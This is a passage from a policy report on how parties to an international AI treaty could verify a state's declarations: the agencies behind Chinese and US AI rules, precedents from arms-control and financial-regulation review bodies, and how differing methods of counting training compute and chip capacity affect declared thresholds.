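China's foreign ministry would probably deliver the country's declaration, but it is poorly placed to know whether the rules work. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes the ministry as lacking the technical capacity, rank and budget to direct the agencies that run AI policy.

The CAC is the obvious authority on what the Interim Measures mean, although it shares enforcement with the other agencies that issued them. No civilian regulator could say much about military computing. The other parties also could not rely on the China AI Safety and Development Association, which foreign officials sometimes treat as the counterpart of a government testing institute. According to Asia Society, it is a network of existing institutions and does not test models itself.

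The other parties should therefore ask for a commitment signed by the foreign ministry and an account of the law from each agency that enforces it. Inspectors can then compare the agencies' accounts and find any differences that a single polished statement would have hidden.

### Federal practice and state law in the United States

The US government has similar gaps between expertise and authority, but American rules fail different tests. The federal government examines some frontier models before release but cannot require these examinations. Its export controls are binding but were not designed to regulate training. State legislatures also make AI rules, and the federal government is trying to restrain them.

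A US executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a classified process for evaluating what advanced models can do in cyberattacks. It encourages developers to give the government up to 30 days' access before release. According to Asia Society, participation is voluntary and the benchmark used to decide which models qualify is classified. If the United States declared that it tests frontier models before release, it could point to this order and perhaps to actual tests. But a foreign inspector couldn't determine which models the order covers, and a developer could decline to take part without breaking any rule.

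The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, has more experience testing models than any other part of the government. Five major developers have agreed to let it evaluate their systems, but it cannot license a model or block its release. In June 2026 officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations while the government put the order into effect. Published evaluations would have been some of the best evidence that the testing happens.

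Export controls are binding, and officials have applied them to a model as well as to chips. Asia Society reports that the government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5, out of concern that adversaries could bypass its safeguards. *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) argues that Washington now effectively has a licensing system for AI models. Officials may well have as much power in practice as such a system would give them. But the difference between export control and licensing matters for a treaty, because export rules govern who may receive a model or chip and do not require a company to get permission before it trains a model for its own American staff.

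The clearest binding duties are in US state law. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and all frontier developers to report serious incidents to the state. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The AI Governance Handbook, an online guide, also lists binding AI laws in Texas and Colorado. Start dates also need checking. Colorado's legislature postponed its law from February to June 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, has a start date in January 2027.

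A federal declaration that relied on these laws might cite a law the government was trying to remove. In December 2025 President Trump signed an order directing federal officials to challenge state AI laws that conflict with his policy. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so California's law remains valid unless Congress or a court displaces it. Other parties should ask the federal government to identify which duties come from the states and to promise to notify them if any of those duties ends. The declaration should not include the draft "Great American AI Act" in the House of Representatives, which MacCarthy mentions, unless Congress passes it.

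### How other treaty bodies review domestic law

Several international bodies already read national laws and ask whether governments apply them. Their procedures range from a yes-or-no form to visits by foreign experts.

UN Security Council resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, requires all states to have and enforce laws that stop groups such as terrorists from getting nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The Council's 1540 Committee keeps a long table, called a matrix, on each state. According to the Committee's *1540 Matrices*, experts fill in the matrix from the state's own reports and other official information, then send it to the state for comment. The Committee then approves the matrix, and publishes it if the state consents.

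An "X" in a matrix means the experts found a relevant measure or a specific reference to one. A question mark means the reference may be incomplete or irrelevant, and a blank means there is too little information to enter either. The Committee warns that even an "X" doesn't show that a state has met its obligation, and that the matrices are not for measuring compliance. An AI inspectorate should also distinguish between finding no measure and establishing that none exists.

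By November 2025, 185 UN members had submitted at least one report and eight had not, according to the 1540 Committee's *Briefing to the Security Council by the Chair* (2025). The Committee is updating the matrices for a full review in 2027, although its group of experts has vacancies (UNODA's *1540er Issue #4* (2026)). South Korea has suggested at the United Nations that the Committee consider whether the template, last revised in 2017, is still adequate. A template for AI rules would probably become outdated much faster.

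The Biological Weapons Convention has an even lighter procedure. Its parties have agreed to exchange several forms each year, including one on legislation. On that form, a government ticks "yes" or "no" for whether it has laws, regulations or other measures on prohibited weapons, exports, imports, and laboratory safety and security, and whether it changed any of them in the past year. It should be ready to supply the texts on request. In recent years, only somewhat more than half of the roughly 190 parties have sent in their forms. The convention has no inspectorate, so nobody is responsible for checking that a "yes" is true.

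Aviation reviews go much further. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how states oversee their airlines, airports and air traffic services. Its auditors ask several hundred standard questions, inspect documents and may visit the country. Five of the eight elements they assess cover what a state has set up, such as legislation, a regulator and trained staff. The other three cover how the state uses these to license, carry out surveillance and fix safety problems. A state's score is the percentage of applicable questions it answers satisfactorily, and the world average has recently been just under 70%.

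ICAO cannot ground an airline. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) describes how national regulators enforce its standards. The US Federal Aviation Administration runs its own assessments of how well foreign regulators supervise airlines, and can restrict airlines from countries that fall short. Even a safe airline can therefore face restrictions if its home regulator is weak. The agency downgraded Mexico in May 2021, which stopped Mexican airlines from adding new American routes, and restored the country's rating in September 2023.

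The FATF separates law from practice most sharply. Experts from other countries first compare a state's laws with 40 recommendations and rate each one from "compliant" to "non-compliant". They then visit for about two weeks, interview officials and companies, and rate eleven results on a separate scale, from "high" to "low" effectiveness. One result is whether the authorities investigate and prosecute money laundering. The country has to prove its effectiveness with statistics and examples. Members discuss the report before the FATF publishes it.

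In an April 2022 review of the results, the FATF found that 76% of countries had satisfactory laws, up from 36% ten years earlier. Practice was far behind the laws. For example, about half of the countries had the laws needed to find out who really owns a company, but only 9% were getting effective results. If State A's licensing law followed this pattern, the other parties could learn very little from its text about whether companies obey it.

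An AI inspectorate could adopt both FATF scales. Under the first, it would check whether State A's statute covers every type of developer the treaty mentions. Under the second, it might ask whether developers who need licences apply for them and whether the regulator would notice if they didn't. This would be expensive. Frontier training also offers far fewer cases to study than money laundering does. With only a handful of large runs a year in most countries, statistics would mean little, so inspectors would have to examine individual decisions.

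### Believing a promise about the future

State A may also promise to keep requiring licences or to have its regulator let inspectors see its files. Whether such a promise binds State A is separate from whether the other parties should believe it. Human rights courts have more experience than most in deciding whether to believe a state's promises, because governments often want to deport people to countries that torture prisoners and offer assurances that the person being deported will be safe.

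*Othman v. United Kingdom* (2012) concerned Britain's plan to deport Omar Othman, a cleric better known as Abu Qatada, to Jordan, where courts had convicted him in his absence of terrorist conspiracies. Jordan had promised in a 2005 memorandum to treat deported prisoners humanely. The European Court of Human Rights said that, in rare cases, conditions in a country could be so bad that no assurance would be enough. In other cases, a court should look at the quality of the assurance and whether the country's practices make it reliable. The European Court listed eleven factors to consider, which the table groups and adapts to State A.

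| What the Court considered | The equivalent for State A |
|---|---|
| Whether the government disclosed the terms, and whether they are specific | The exact text of the promise, including any exemptions |
| Who gave the assurance, whether that person can bind the state, and whether local authorities will obey | A minister's signature, and provincial officials who follow the national regulator |
| Whether the promised treatment is already lawful there | A statute that already requires the licence |
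| Whether the state belongs to the European human rights convention, how strong relations are, and whether it has kept similar promises | State A's other commitments and its record of keeping them |
| Whether anyone can verify compliance, including through the prisoner's lawyers | Access to licensing files, staff and companies |
| Whether the state has an effective system against torture, cooperates with monitors and punishes offenders | A regulator that investigates and penalises companies |
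| Whether the state has ill-treated this person before | Earlier unlicensed runs at the same laboratory |
| Whether courts in the sending state have examined the assurance | An independent review by another party |

The Court accepted Jordan's promise not to ill-treat Othman because senior officials had given it, it was detailed, and a Jordanian human rights group would visit him in prison. The group had little experience of such work, but the judges thought its visits would still help. They still blocked the deportation because there was a real risk that a Jordanian court would convict Othman with evidence obtained by torturing other people, which would make his trial flagrantly unfair. The assurances did not remove that risk. Britain and Jordan then agreed a treaty with specific guarantees on such evidence. Othman left Britain in July 2013, and a Jordanian court acquitted him the following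 year.

Human rights groups object that a government which already breaks a treaty against torture is unlikely to respect an unenforceable promise on the same subject. The objection also applies to AI. If State A has neglected its treaty duty to license training runs, a second promise to do so is worth having only if it adds something new, such as a deadline, a named official or access that inspectors did not have before. Compliance is also harder to monitor for AI than for torture, because a prisoner can tell a visitor that guards have beaten him, while a company that has evaded a licence has good reason to keep quiet.

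### American surveillance law in the European courts

EU law on personal data requires something even closer to a review of State A's statute. Companies may send data freely to a foreign country if the European Commission finds that the country's protection is "essentially equivalent" to the EU's. People affected can challenge that finding, so EU judges have had to examine how American intelligence agencies collect data and who can stop them.

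The European Commission approved a data transfer arrangement called Privacy Shield in 2016, relying partly on written commitments from American officials. The Court of Justice struck it down in July 2020 in *Schrems II*, a case that began with a complaint by the Austrian privacy campaigner Max Schrems. The court held that US surveillance programmes were not limited to what was strictly necessary and that Europeans could not enforce their rights against US agencies in court.

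The United States had tried to meet the last objection by appointing an ombudsperson in the State Department to handle complaints. American officials had promised that intelligence agencies would correct any violation she found, but the Court found nothing that gave her the legal power to make decisions binding on the agencies. She also reported to the Secretary of State, and no special guarantees protected her from dismissal. The equivalent for State A's licensing rule would be an official who has no power to enforce it.

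The United States responded with an executive order in October 2022. The order limited surveillance to what is necessary and proportionate, and led to a new Data Protection Review Court, whose decisions bind the agencies. The Commission approved transfers again in July 2023. Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul the approval, arguing that the new American court was not independent and that agencies could still collect data in bulk without prior permission.

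The General Court dismissed his case in September 2025. It noted that the attorney general could dismiss the review court's judges only for cause, and that neither the attorney general nor the agencies could interfere in their work. It also held that EU law allowed bulk collection without prior permission as long as judges could review it afterwards. The different outcomes make sense because the second set of commitments came with an institution that could enforce them, although that institution still rested on an executive order that a president can revoke.

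The judges assessed American law as it stood when the Commission approved it in 2023, so they did not consider President Trump's removal of the three Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board in January 2025. The board, which has a role in reviewing the new safeguards, lost its quorum as a result. The General Court pointed out that the Commission must keep monitoring American law and can suspend or withdraw its approval. Latombe appealed to the Court of Justice in October 2025. Any approval of State A's licensing law should likewise have an expiry date, and certain events, such as the dismissal of the state's chief regulator, should trigger an early review.

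### Certifying countries instead of companies

In 2023, Trager and colleagues proposed an AI regime built around reviews of this kind. An International AI Organization would set minimum standards for civilian AI and certify whole jurisdictions rather than individual firms or projects. To be certified, a state would have to put the standards into its law and show that it could reliably enforce them. Trager and colleagues drew on precedents from aviation, shipping and the FATF, and they suggest judging enforcement by results, as the FATF does.

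In one version, a certified state would license training runs above a set amount of compute, the firms that carry them out, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. National regulators would deal with the companies. States without the money or staff for this could ask the organisation to monitor firms for them, but would still impose any penalties themselves.

Participating states would put pressure on uncertified countries by refusing to import products that use AI from them, and could also refuse to export advanced chips to them. Trager, Kreps and Harack, in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, say that a jurisdiction could face these restrictions either because its rules are too lax or because it fails to enforce them. To get a certificate, a state might also have to write the trade bans into its own law. Punishment would then be the default,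 and governments would have to make an effort to avoid it, whereas most international agreements rely on someone volunteering to punish a violator.

The main argument for certifying countries is that it helps protect secrets. An international inspector who tested frontier models inside a laboratory might learn how to build them, and rival governments would worry about where that knowledge went. Leaving the testing to the home regulator reduces this risk, but the international body must then rely on that regulator's account of what it found, so it still has to decide whether to believe State A. Hans Blix, a former head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, once compared his inspectors to a lift company and observed that a sign saying the owner had inspected the lift would be less credible.

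The paper acknowledges several difficulties. The leading AI powers have less in common on AI than on aviation or stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. If a major market left the stricter version of the scheme, others might follow. Governments may be unable to set good technical standards without knowledge that the leading companies refuse to share. Software is also harder to stop at a border than an aircraft.

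The trade threat is less believable against the largest producers because other economies depend on them. MacCarthy cites an estimate that Chinese open models account for more than a third of business use on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models. He doubts that Washington could organise a worldwide boycott of Chinese AI. He proposes instead that authorised auditors test the models themselves, wherever they come from, against common standards for cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. This would avoid passing judgment on a whole country, but auditors would see only models that someone wanted to distribute and would miss any that a company trained in secret and kept to itself.

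A certificate for State A would not reveal the run either if its regulator did not know about it. It would show that the regulator had adequate laws, staff and practices when the reviewers visited. The proposal also excludes AI that governments build for their armed forces or intelligence services, so State A could keep its certificate while training a model of any size in a military data centre.

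## What a declared compute threshold counts

Even if State A's regulator enforces the licence rule faithfully, the other parties may not know which models it covers. The rule depends on a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and FLOP can be counted in several ways, so two states can declare the same threshold and apply it to different models.

### One model, two totals

A rule of thumb estimates training compute as 6 × parameters × tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

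Suppose a company in State A trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 13.3 trillion tokens:

6 × (100 × 10^9) × (13.3 × 10^12) ≈ 8 × 10^24 FLOP.

This stage, called pre-training, gives the model its general knowledge of language and the world. The company then uses another 4 × 10^24 FLOP on post-training, which teaches the model to follow instructions and solve problems, bringing the total to 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. If State A counts only pre-training and State B counts both stages, the model is 20% below the threshold in State A, where it needs no licence, and 20% above it in State B.

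The formula works for "dense" models, which use every parameter on every token. Many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters on each token. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but used about 37 billion of them on each of its 14.8 trillion training tokens. The correct estimate of its training compute is about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, but putting all 671 billion parameters into the formula would give 6 × 10^25.

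A developer can also work from the hardware. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) accept either method and give the second as

FLOP = number of chips × seconds of use × peak speed × share of peak achieved.

The two methods rarely agree exactly. For example, developers often save memory by making chips repeat some calculations. The Commission lets developers leave this repeated work out of the total, but a record of how busy the chips were may include it.

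### Which laws use a threshold

Three laws with compute thresholds were in force in early December 2026, and New York's was due to follow on 1 January 2027.

| Law | What it counts | Who reports | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP, including pre-training, fine-tuning and making synthetic data | The provider notifies the Commission within two weeks | Model evaluations, risk reduction, incident reports, cybersecurity |
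| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations, including fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes | The developer publishes a report on each new model and sends incident reports to the state | Developers with revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same as California | Large developers register with the state; developers report incidents within 72 hours | Much the same as California |
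| South Korea's AI Basic Act | At least 10^26 FLOP in total, if the system also meets two other tests | The provider reports to the science minister | Risk assessment and reduction, and a risk management system |

None of these laws requires a company to get permission before training a model, so State A's licence would be stricter than all of them.

The EU gives a treaty body the most to check because providers have to submit a figure. A provider must estimate its compute before the main pre-training run starts and keep checking the total afterwards. If it expects to cross the threshold, it must report the amount to two significant figures and explain its method. A model that crosses the threshold is presumed to be among the most capable, but the provider can try to rebut this. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that the counting rules are only guidance, and the EU's Court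 of Justice could read the AI Act differently. Meanwhile, the Commission enforces the Act according to its own reading.

California's definition, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers "integer or floating-point operations". The reports that developers must publish do not have to include a compute figure, so an outsider can learn that a company treats its model as covered without learning how the company counted those operations.

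New York copied this definition in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which the governor signed in March 2026, according to the legal briefing *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The state has since opened the portal where large developers must register, The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reported. A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety And Education Act* (2026) explains that the version she had signed three months earlier was different because it also required compute costs above $100 million. That version also covered some models made by distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's outputs. A declaration that cited "the RAISE Act" without a date could refer to either version.

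South Korea applies two other tests alongside compute, which Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026) lists as cutting-edge technology and a likely wide and significant impact on fundamental rights. A model could use 10^27 FLOP and still fall outside the rule if the ministry thought its impact on rights was small. The government is generally holding off on investigations and fines for at least a year from January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*.

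The Asia Business Daily reported in September 2025 that no model anywhere yet met the Korean compute standard. The research group Epoch AI had already estimated that xAI's Grok 4 used several times 10^26 FLOP. xAI had not published a total, so neither claim was based on a declared figure.

China does not appear to use a compute threshold. The duties in its Interim Measures depend on whether a company offers a service to the public. If China and State A both declared that they regulate frontier models, the other parties could not compare the two rules numerically.

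### Choices that change the count

Chips can store numbers in formats of different lengths, such as 8, 16 or 32 bits. Shorter formats are faster but less precise. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its format. Another state might count in 16-bit operations, with each 8-bit operation counting as half. If the company in State A used 8-bit arithmetic throughout, that other state would count its 1.2 × 10^25 operations as 6 × 10^24, well below the threshold.

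All four laws count the compute used for fine-tuning when the original developer does it, but a different company may take a finished model and train it further. In the EU, that company normally becomes a provider with its own duties if it uses more than a third of the original model's training compute, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. In the running example, post-training took half as much compute as pre-training, so a second company that did this work would qualify as a provider.

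California's wording is less clear. Suppose one company uses 8 × 10^25 FLOP to train a model and another uses 4 × 10^25 to train it further. The model's total passes 10^26, but arguably neither company is a "frontier developer", which California defines as someone who has used, or intends to use, that much compute to train a model.

Reinforcement learning is a form of post-training in which a model attempts many problems, software scores the attempts, and training makes successful approaches more likely. By the rule of thumb above, generating the attempts takes about a quarter of the operations if the model learns from all of them, and more than half if it learns from fewer than a third. A state that counted only the operations used to adjust the parameters would leave out those used to generate the attempts. The Commission uses that narrow count for a lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, which helps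 decide whether a model counts as general-purpose. For the 10^25 threshold, it asks for all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. This probably includes generating the attempts, but the Commission excludes the compute used to train a separate model that scores them.

How to count synthetic data, meaning text that a model writes for use in training, may be the easiest choice to exploit. The Commission counts the compute used to generate this text, so if a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10, all 100 count. But it does not count the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, because a developer may be unable to tell that data from other public text.

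A model uses about two operations per parameter to generate a token. Suppose the example company stopped after pre-training, but had used another 100-billion-parameter model to generate 12 trillion tokens, some of which went into the training data. Generating those tokens adds 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP and brings the total to 1.04 × 10^25. If the company had put the synthetic text online, the count would be 8 × 10^24, although the trained model would be identical.

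Whether a failed run counts depends on what the developer keeps from it. If a first attempt at pre-training fails after 3 × 10^24 FLOP and the company starts again from nothing, the Commission probably would not count that compute, because only the staff learned from it. If the new run starts from the old parameters, the earlier compute counts. Electricity bills would show the same consumption in both cases.

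A developer can also split training among several sites. The EU counts the compute used to train a model regardless of where the training takes place, and if a developer trains two models separately and merges their parameters, both runs count. A state whose law covered only compute used on its own territory would count only the part of a run that took place there. If State A and State B each hosted 6 × 10^24 FLOP of the same run, both could truthfully declare that no run above 10^25 FLOP had taken place within their borders.

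Even with identical rules, the estimates are rough. The Commission accepts a figure that the provider believes is accurate to within 30%. A company could therefore report 8 × 10^24 in good faith when the true total was 1.04 × 10^25. A treaty with a limit of 10^25 could require notification from about 7.7 × 10^24, because with a 30% margin, any higher estimate could mean a true total above the limit.

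### How a draft treaty defines its limits

The most detailed treaty text on this subject is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI is an American non-profit that expects artificial superintelligence to cause human extinction if developers build it with anything like current methods. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition. No government has adopted the draft, and Scher and colleagues describe its numbers as best guesses.

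| Training run | Rule in the MIRI draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | The state reports the run before it starts, and American and Chinese inspectors must approve it in writing |
| Above 10^24 | Prohibited, apart from exceptions such as medical technology |
| Post-training above 10^23 | Prohibited |

These limits are far lower than those in national law. Pre-training alone would put our example model eight times over the main limit. The separate cap on post-training applies to models that already exist. By mid-2025, 50 to 100 models had used more than 10^24 FLOP, and anyone can download many of them. Governments cannot easily stop people from using those models, but they could stop large-scale further training of them.

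The draft makes the state responsible for reporting, whereas the national laws put the duty on companies. The state must also give the coalition's technical staff access to the training code and data, which would let them check what a reported total includes.

To account for numerical precision, the draft counts either the actual number of operations or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. Switching to 8-bit arithmetic would not reduce a developer's total, and switching to 32-bit would increase it. This is a better rule for a treaty than the Commission's because neither format gives a developer an advantage.

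The definition of a training run is also broad, covering any process that optimises a model's parameters, including fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and some large searches for the best training settings. Generating synthetic data would probably not count under this wording because it does not adjust any parameters, although the EU counts it. The definitions also lack a rule for adding up successive rounds of post-training. If a developer proposed three rounds of 9 × 10^22 FLOP each, inspectors could refuse to approve the third, but a party could argue that no round had exceeded the cap.

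The draft also requires states to declare every "covered chip cluster", which means any set of chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents of computing capacity. One H100-equivalent is 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Chips belong to the same cluster if they are in one place, have fast enough links between them, or work together over a network.

Scher and colleagues chose 16 partly because 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few individuals own that many. The number also fits the training limits. Using 8-bit arithmetic at half their peak speed, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. An undeclared cluster just under the limit could therefore do some unmonitored training, but a prohibited run would be very slow.

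### Why national totals are hard to compare

State A's declaration of 200,000 H100-equivalents also needs a precise unit. China reports its national computing capacity in exaflops, or 10^18 operations per second. Its National Data Administration put the total at 280 exaflops at the end of 2024, including 90 of "intelligent computing", the official term for capacity meant mainly for AI. The industry ministry reported 788 exaflops of intelligent computing for mid-2025.

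Much of the increase in China's reported AI capacity over six months probably comes from a change of unit, since China almost certainly did not build nearly eight times its existing capacity in that time. The later figure is for 16-bit arithmetic, whereas earlier official totals appear to use 32-bit arithmetic, which runs much more slowly on AI chips.

The choice of format also greatly changes the figure State A declares. An H100's rated peak is about 67 trillion operations per second in standard 32-bit arithmetic, 990 trillion in 16-bit and nearly 2,000 trillion in 8-bit. State A could therefore correctly declare its 200,000 H100s as 13, 198 or 396 exaflops. China's 788 exaflops comes to about 800,000 H100-equivalents in 16-bit arithmetic, but a reader who took it for a 32-bit figure would calculate almost 12 million.

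National totals can also differ in what they cover. One government might include ordinary server processors, scientific supercomputers and uninstalled chips, while another leaves out its armed forces and private companies. A third might count foreign chips that its companies rent. The United States does not appear to publish an official total to compare with China's.

A rate is also easy to confuse with a total. Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* described the threshold in a draft of the Korean decree as 10^26 operations per second. A computer that fast would need about 100 billion H100 chips. The final rule counts the total operations used in training, however long the training takes.

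A treaty could avoid most of these problems by having each state declare how many chips it has of each model. The other parties could then convert these numbers into any unit they liked, and inspectors could count the chips.

### When is a wrong count a false declaration?

Suppose State A declares that no unlicensed run has exceeded 10^25 FLOP, and another party learns about the company's 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP model. How serious this is depends on the treaty's counting rules and what State A knew.

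| Circumstances | Best description |
|---|---|
| The treaty counts post-training, and the regulator's own file gives the total as 1.2 × 10^25 | A false declaration |
| The company estimated 9 × 10^24 before the run by a documented method, and State A did not yet know the final total | An honest mistake, which State A should correct |
| The treaty counts "training", and State A disclosed that it took this to mean pre-training | An honest ambiguity |
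| The treaty gives only the number 10^25, and every party uses its own national method | A drafting fault |

State A may have interpreted an ambiguous rule honestly even if a tribunal later rejects its interpretation. But State A would lose much of its credibility if it had counted differently elsewhere. If the company had notified the European Commission of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and State A's regulator knew this, State A would have to explain why it had told the treaty body that the model was below the threshold. Changing the method just after a large run, or publishing a synthetic dataset days before a declaration was due, would also look suspicious.

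The United States and the Soviet Union argued for years over a numerical limit of this kind. Their 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent, capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. The two governments agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations. Each side estimated the size of the other's explosions from seismic waves. In the 1980s the United States accused the Soviet Union of likely violations, but many seismologists thought the American method overestimated the size of Soviet tests because the rock at the main Soviet site transmitted the waves better than the rock in Nevada. The treaty entered into force only in 1990, after the two sides agreed on ways to measure large explosions at the test site.

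A compute treaty should therefore settle the counting method along with the limit, and allow for small errors. It should also make states declare pre-training, post-training, synthetic data and abandoned runs separately within each total, and state the number format. If the parties later disagreed about what the limit covered, they would at least have the figures to recalculate the total. It would also be worth copying the provision in California's law that requires state officials to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after, whether to update its definitions, taking into account whether outsiders can verify which models and developers those definitions cover.

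### Does compute still track capability?

Governments chose compute because they could measure it. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. The Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy" for capability and says it will keep looking for alternatives.

Compute becomes a worse proxy for capability as training methods improve. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to train a language model to a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. If that pace continued for three years, a 10^24 FLOP run at the end would produce a model as good as one that took more than 2 × 10^25 FLOP at the start. A fixed limit would then permit models that its drafters had meant to prohibit.

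Some capable models are already below the EU's threshold. Scher and colleagues put DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10^24, and describe both as near the frontier of 2025. Distillation, which trains a smaller model on a larger model's outputs, is one way to get more capability from less training. The Commission does not count the compute that trained the larger model, and New York dropped its rule on distilled models before the law took effect. Developers can also improve a finished model's answers by letting it work longer on each question. None of these thresholds counts that compute, because it is not used for training.

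These are strong reasons to doubt that a model below the threshold is safe, but weaker reasons to abandon thresholds. A company can still estimate its compute before a run starts, and large runs need thousands of chips that outsiders have some chance of finding. The EU's approach is sensible because it treats the threshold as a presumption and lets the Commission designate a model below it if the model's capabilities or impact warrant it. But that decision requires judging a model's abilities, and rival governments would find it much harder to agree on those than on a number of operations.

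A treaty would also need a quick way to change its threshold. In the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body can change it immediately if waiting would create a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the coalition's Executive Council, initially the United States and China, approves it. A run could be legal when it started and over the limit a week later, so State A's declaration would have to give the date of each run and the threshold that applied on that date.

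## Correct and complete declarations in nuclear and chemical treaties

Once the parties have agreed how to count chips and training runs, inspectors can test the figures State A has declared. A declaration is correct if everything in it is true, and complete if it includes everything the state had to declare. Inspectors can check correctness at the declared sites, but to check completeness they have to look for undeclared ones, such as a sixth site in State A.

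The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has the longest experience of checking whether declarations are correct and complete. It concentrated on correctness until the early 1990s, when discoveries in Iraq and North Korea showed that a correct declaration might leave out much of a country's nuclear activity.

### The state's accounts and the inspectors' measurements

States that have promised under the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to acquire nuclear weapons must sign a safeguards agreement with the IAEA. The standard text, known as INFCIRC/153, dates from the early 1970s. According to the IAEA, its drafters wanted international safeguards to build on the work of a national organisation in each state. Each state therefore keeps its own accounts of nuclear material and reports the figures to the IAEA.

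Under paragraph 7 of the IAEA's standard text, inspectors check the findings of the state's accounting system, but their work must include "independent measurements and observations". They should also make full use of the state's system and avoid unnecessary duplication (paragraph 31). A state with good accounts may therefore face lighter inspections, but it will still be inspected.

Inspectors count fuel assemblies and containers, measure some of what is inside, and compare the results with the declared figures and the operator's records, according to Nuclear Engineering International. For each part of a plant, they then calculate

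material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock.

Suppose a store opens the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 120 kg and ships 100 kg. It should hold 520 kg, but inspectors measure 517 kg, so 3 kg is unaccounted for. If the measurements are accurate to within 5 kg, the gap may just be measurement error. The IAEA uses 8 kg of plutonium as the amount from which someone could make a bomb. At a plant that handles 8,000 kg a year, a 1% measurement error is 80 kg, ten times that amount, so accuracy matters a great deal at large plants.

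The standard text also allows random sampling. If 20 of 1,000 containers are secretly empty and inspectors open 100 at random, they have about an 88% chance of finding at least one. But sampling won't find a container that the state never listed.

The agreement covers "all" nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities, not just what the state declares. The IAEA's 35-member Board of Governors confirmed this reading in 1992. Inspectors had therefore long had a legal basis to check whether declarations were complete, but they mostly visited declared plants and checked declared material.

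### Iraq, North Korea and South Africa

Before the 1991 Gulf War, IAEA inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared reactors and fuel at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and reported nothing wrong. Meanwhile, Iraq was running a secret weapons programme, partly in other buildings on the same site. After the war, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to disclose everything and gave inspectors much wider powers. In June 1991, inspectors photographed trucks removing uranium enrichment equipment while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. Iraq admitted to several enrichment projects the following month.

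Iraq's later disclosures were also incomplete. In August 1995 Hussein Kamel, who had overseen the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. Iraq then handed over about half a million pages of documents and admitted that in 1990 it had started a crash effort to make a bomb from reactor fuel that was under IAEA safeguards.

Iraq also shows the danger of treating suspicion as proof. It had destroyed many weapons in 1991 without inspectors present and could not document all of the destruction. In December 2002 it submitted a declaration of about 12,000 pages, which the United States called false and incomplete. The IAEA reported in March 2003 that it had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. After the invasion that month, American investigators found no such programme and no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons.

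In North Korea, inspectors found an omission by examining what the state had declared. In May 1992 it reported having separated about 90 grams of plutonium from damaged fuel rods, all in 1990. Inspectors wiped surfaces in the laboratory and analysed the dust. One form of plutonium slowly decays into americium, and chemists remove the americium when they separate plutonium, so the ratio of the two shows when the plutonium was separated. The samples suggested that North Korea had separated plutonium in 1989, 1990 and 1991. The plutonium it presented also didn't match the waste it said came from the same work.

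North Korea had probably separated more plutonium than it declared, but the IAEA couldn't tell whether the difference was grams or kilograms. American satellite images showed two places that looked like undeclared waste stores, and samples from them might have shown which. When the IAEA asked for a special inspection in February 1993, North Korea replied that the sites were military and refused. In 1994 it unloaded the fuel from its main reactor in a way that destroyed much of the remaining evidence.

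South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991 and declared its stock of highly enriched uranium that autumn. In March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk announced that the country had built six nuclear bombs and dismantled them. The declaration may still have been complete, because the safeguards agreement required South Africa to report its material but not how it had been used.

IAEA teams used the daily operating records of South Africa's enrichment plant to estimate how much uranium it could have produced since the 1970s. They compared the result with the declared stock, interviewed staff and visited former weapons sites. South Africa let them go almost anywhere they asked. The teams found the figures consistent and saw no sign that the weapons programme continued. This was not proof, partly because South Africa had destroyed most of its weapons documents, but its openness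 made the remaining gaps much less worrying than North Korea's.

### What the Additional Protocol added

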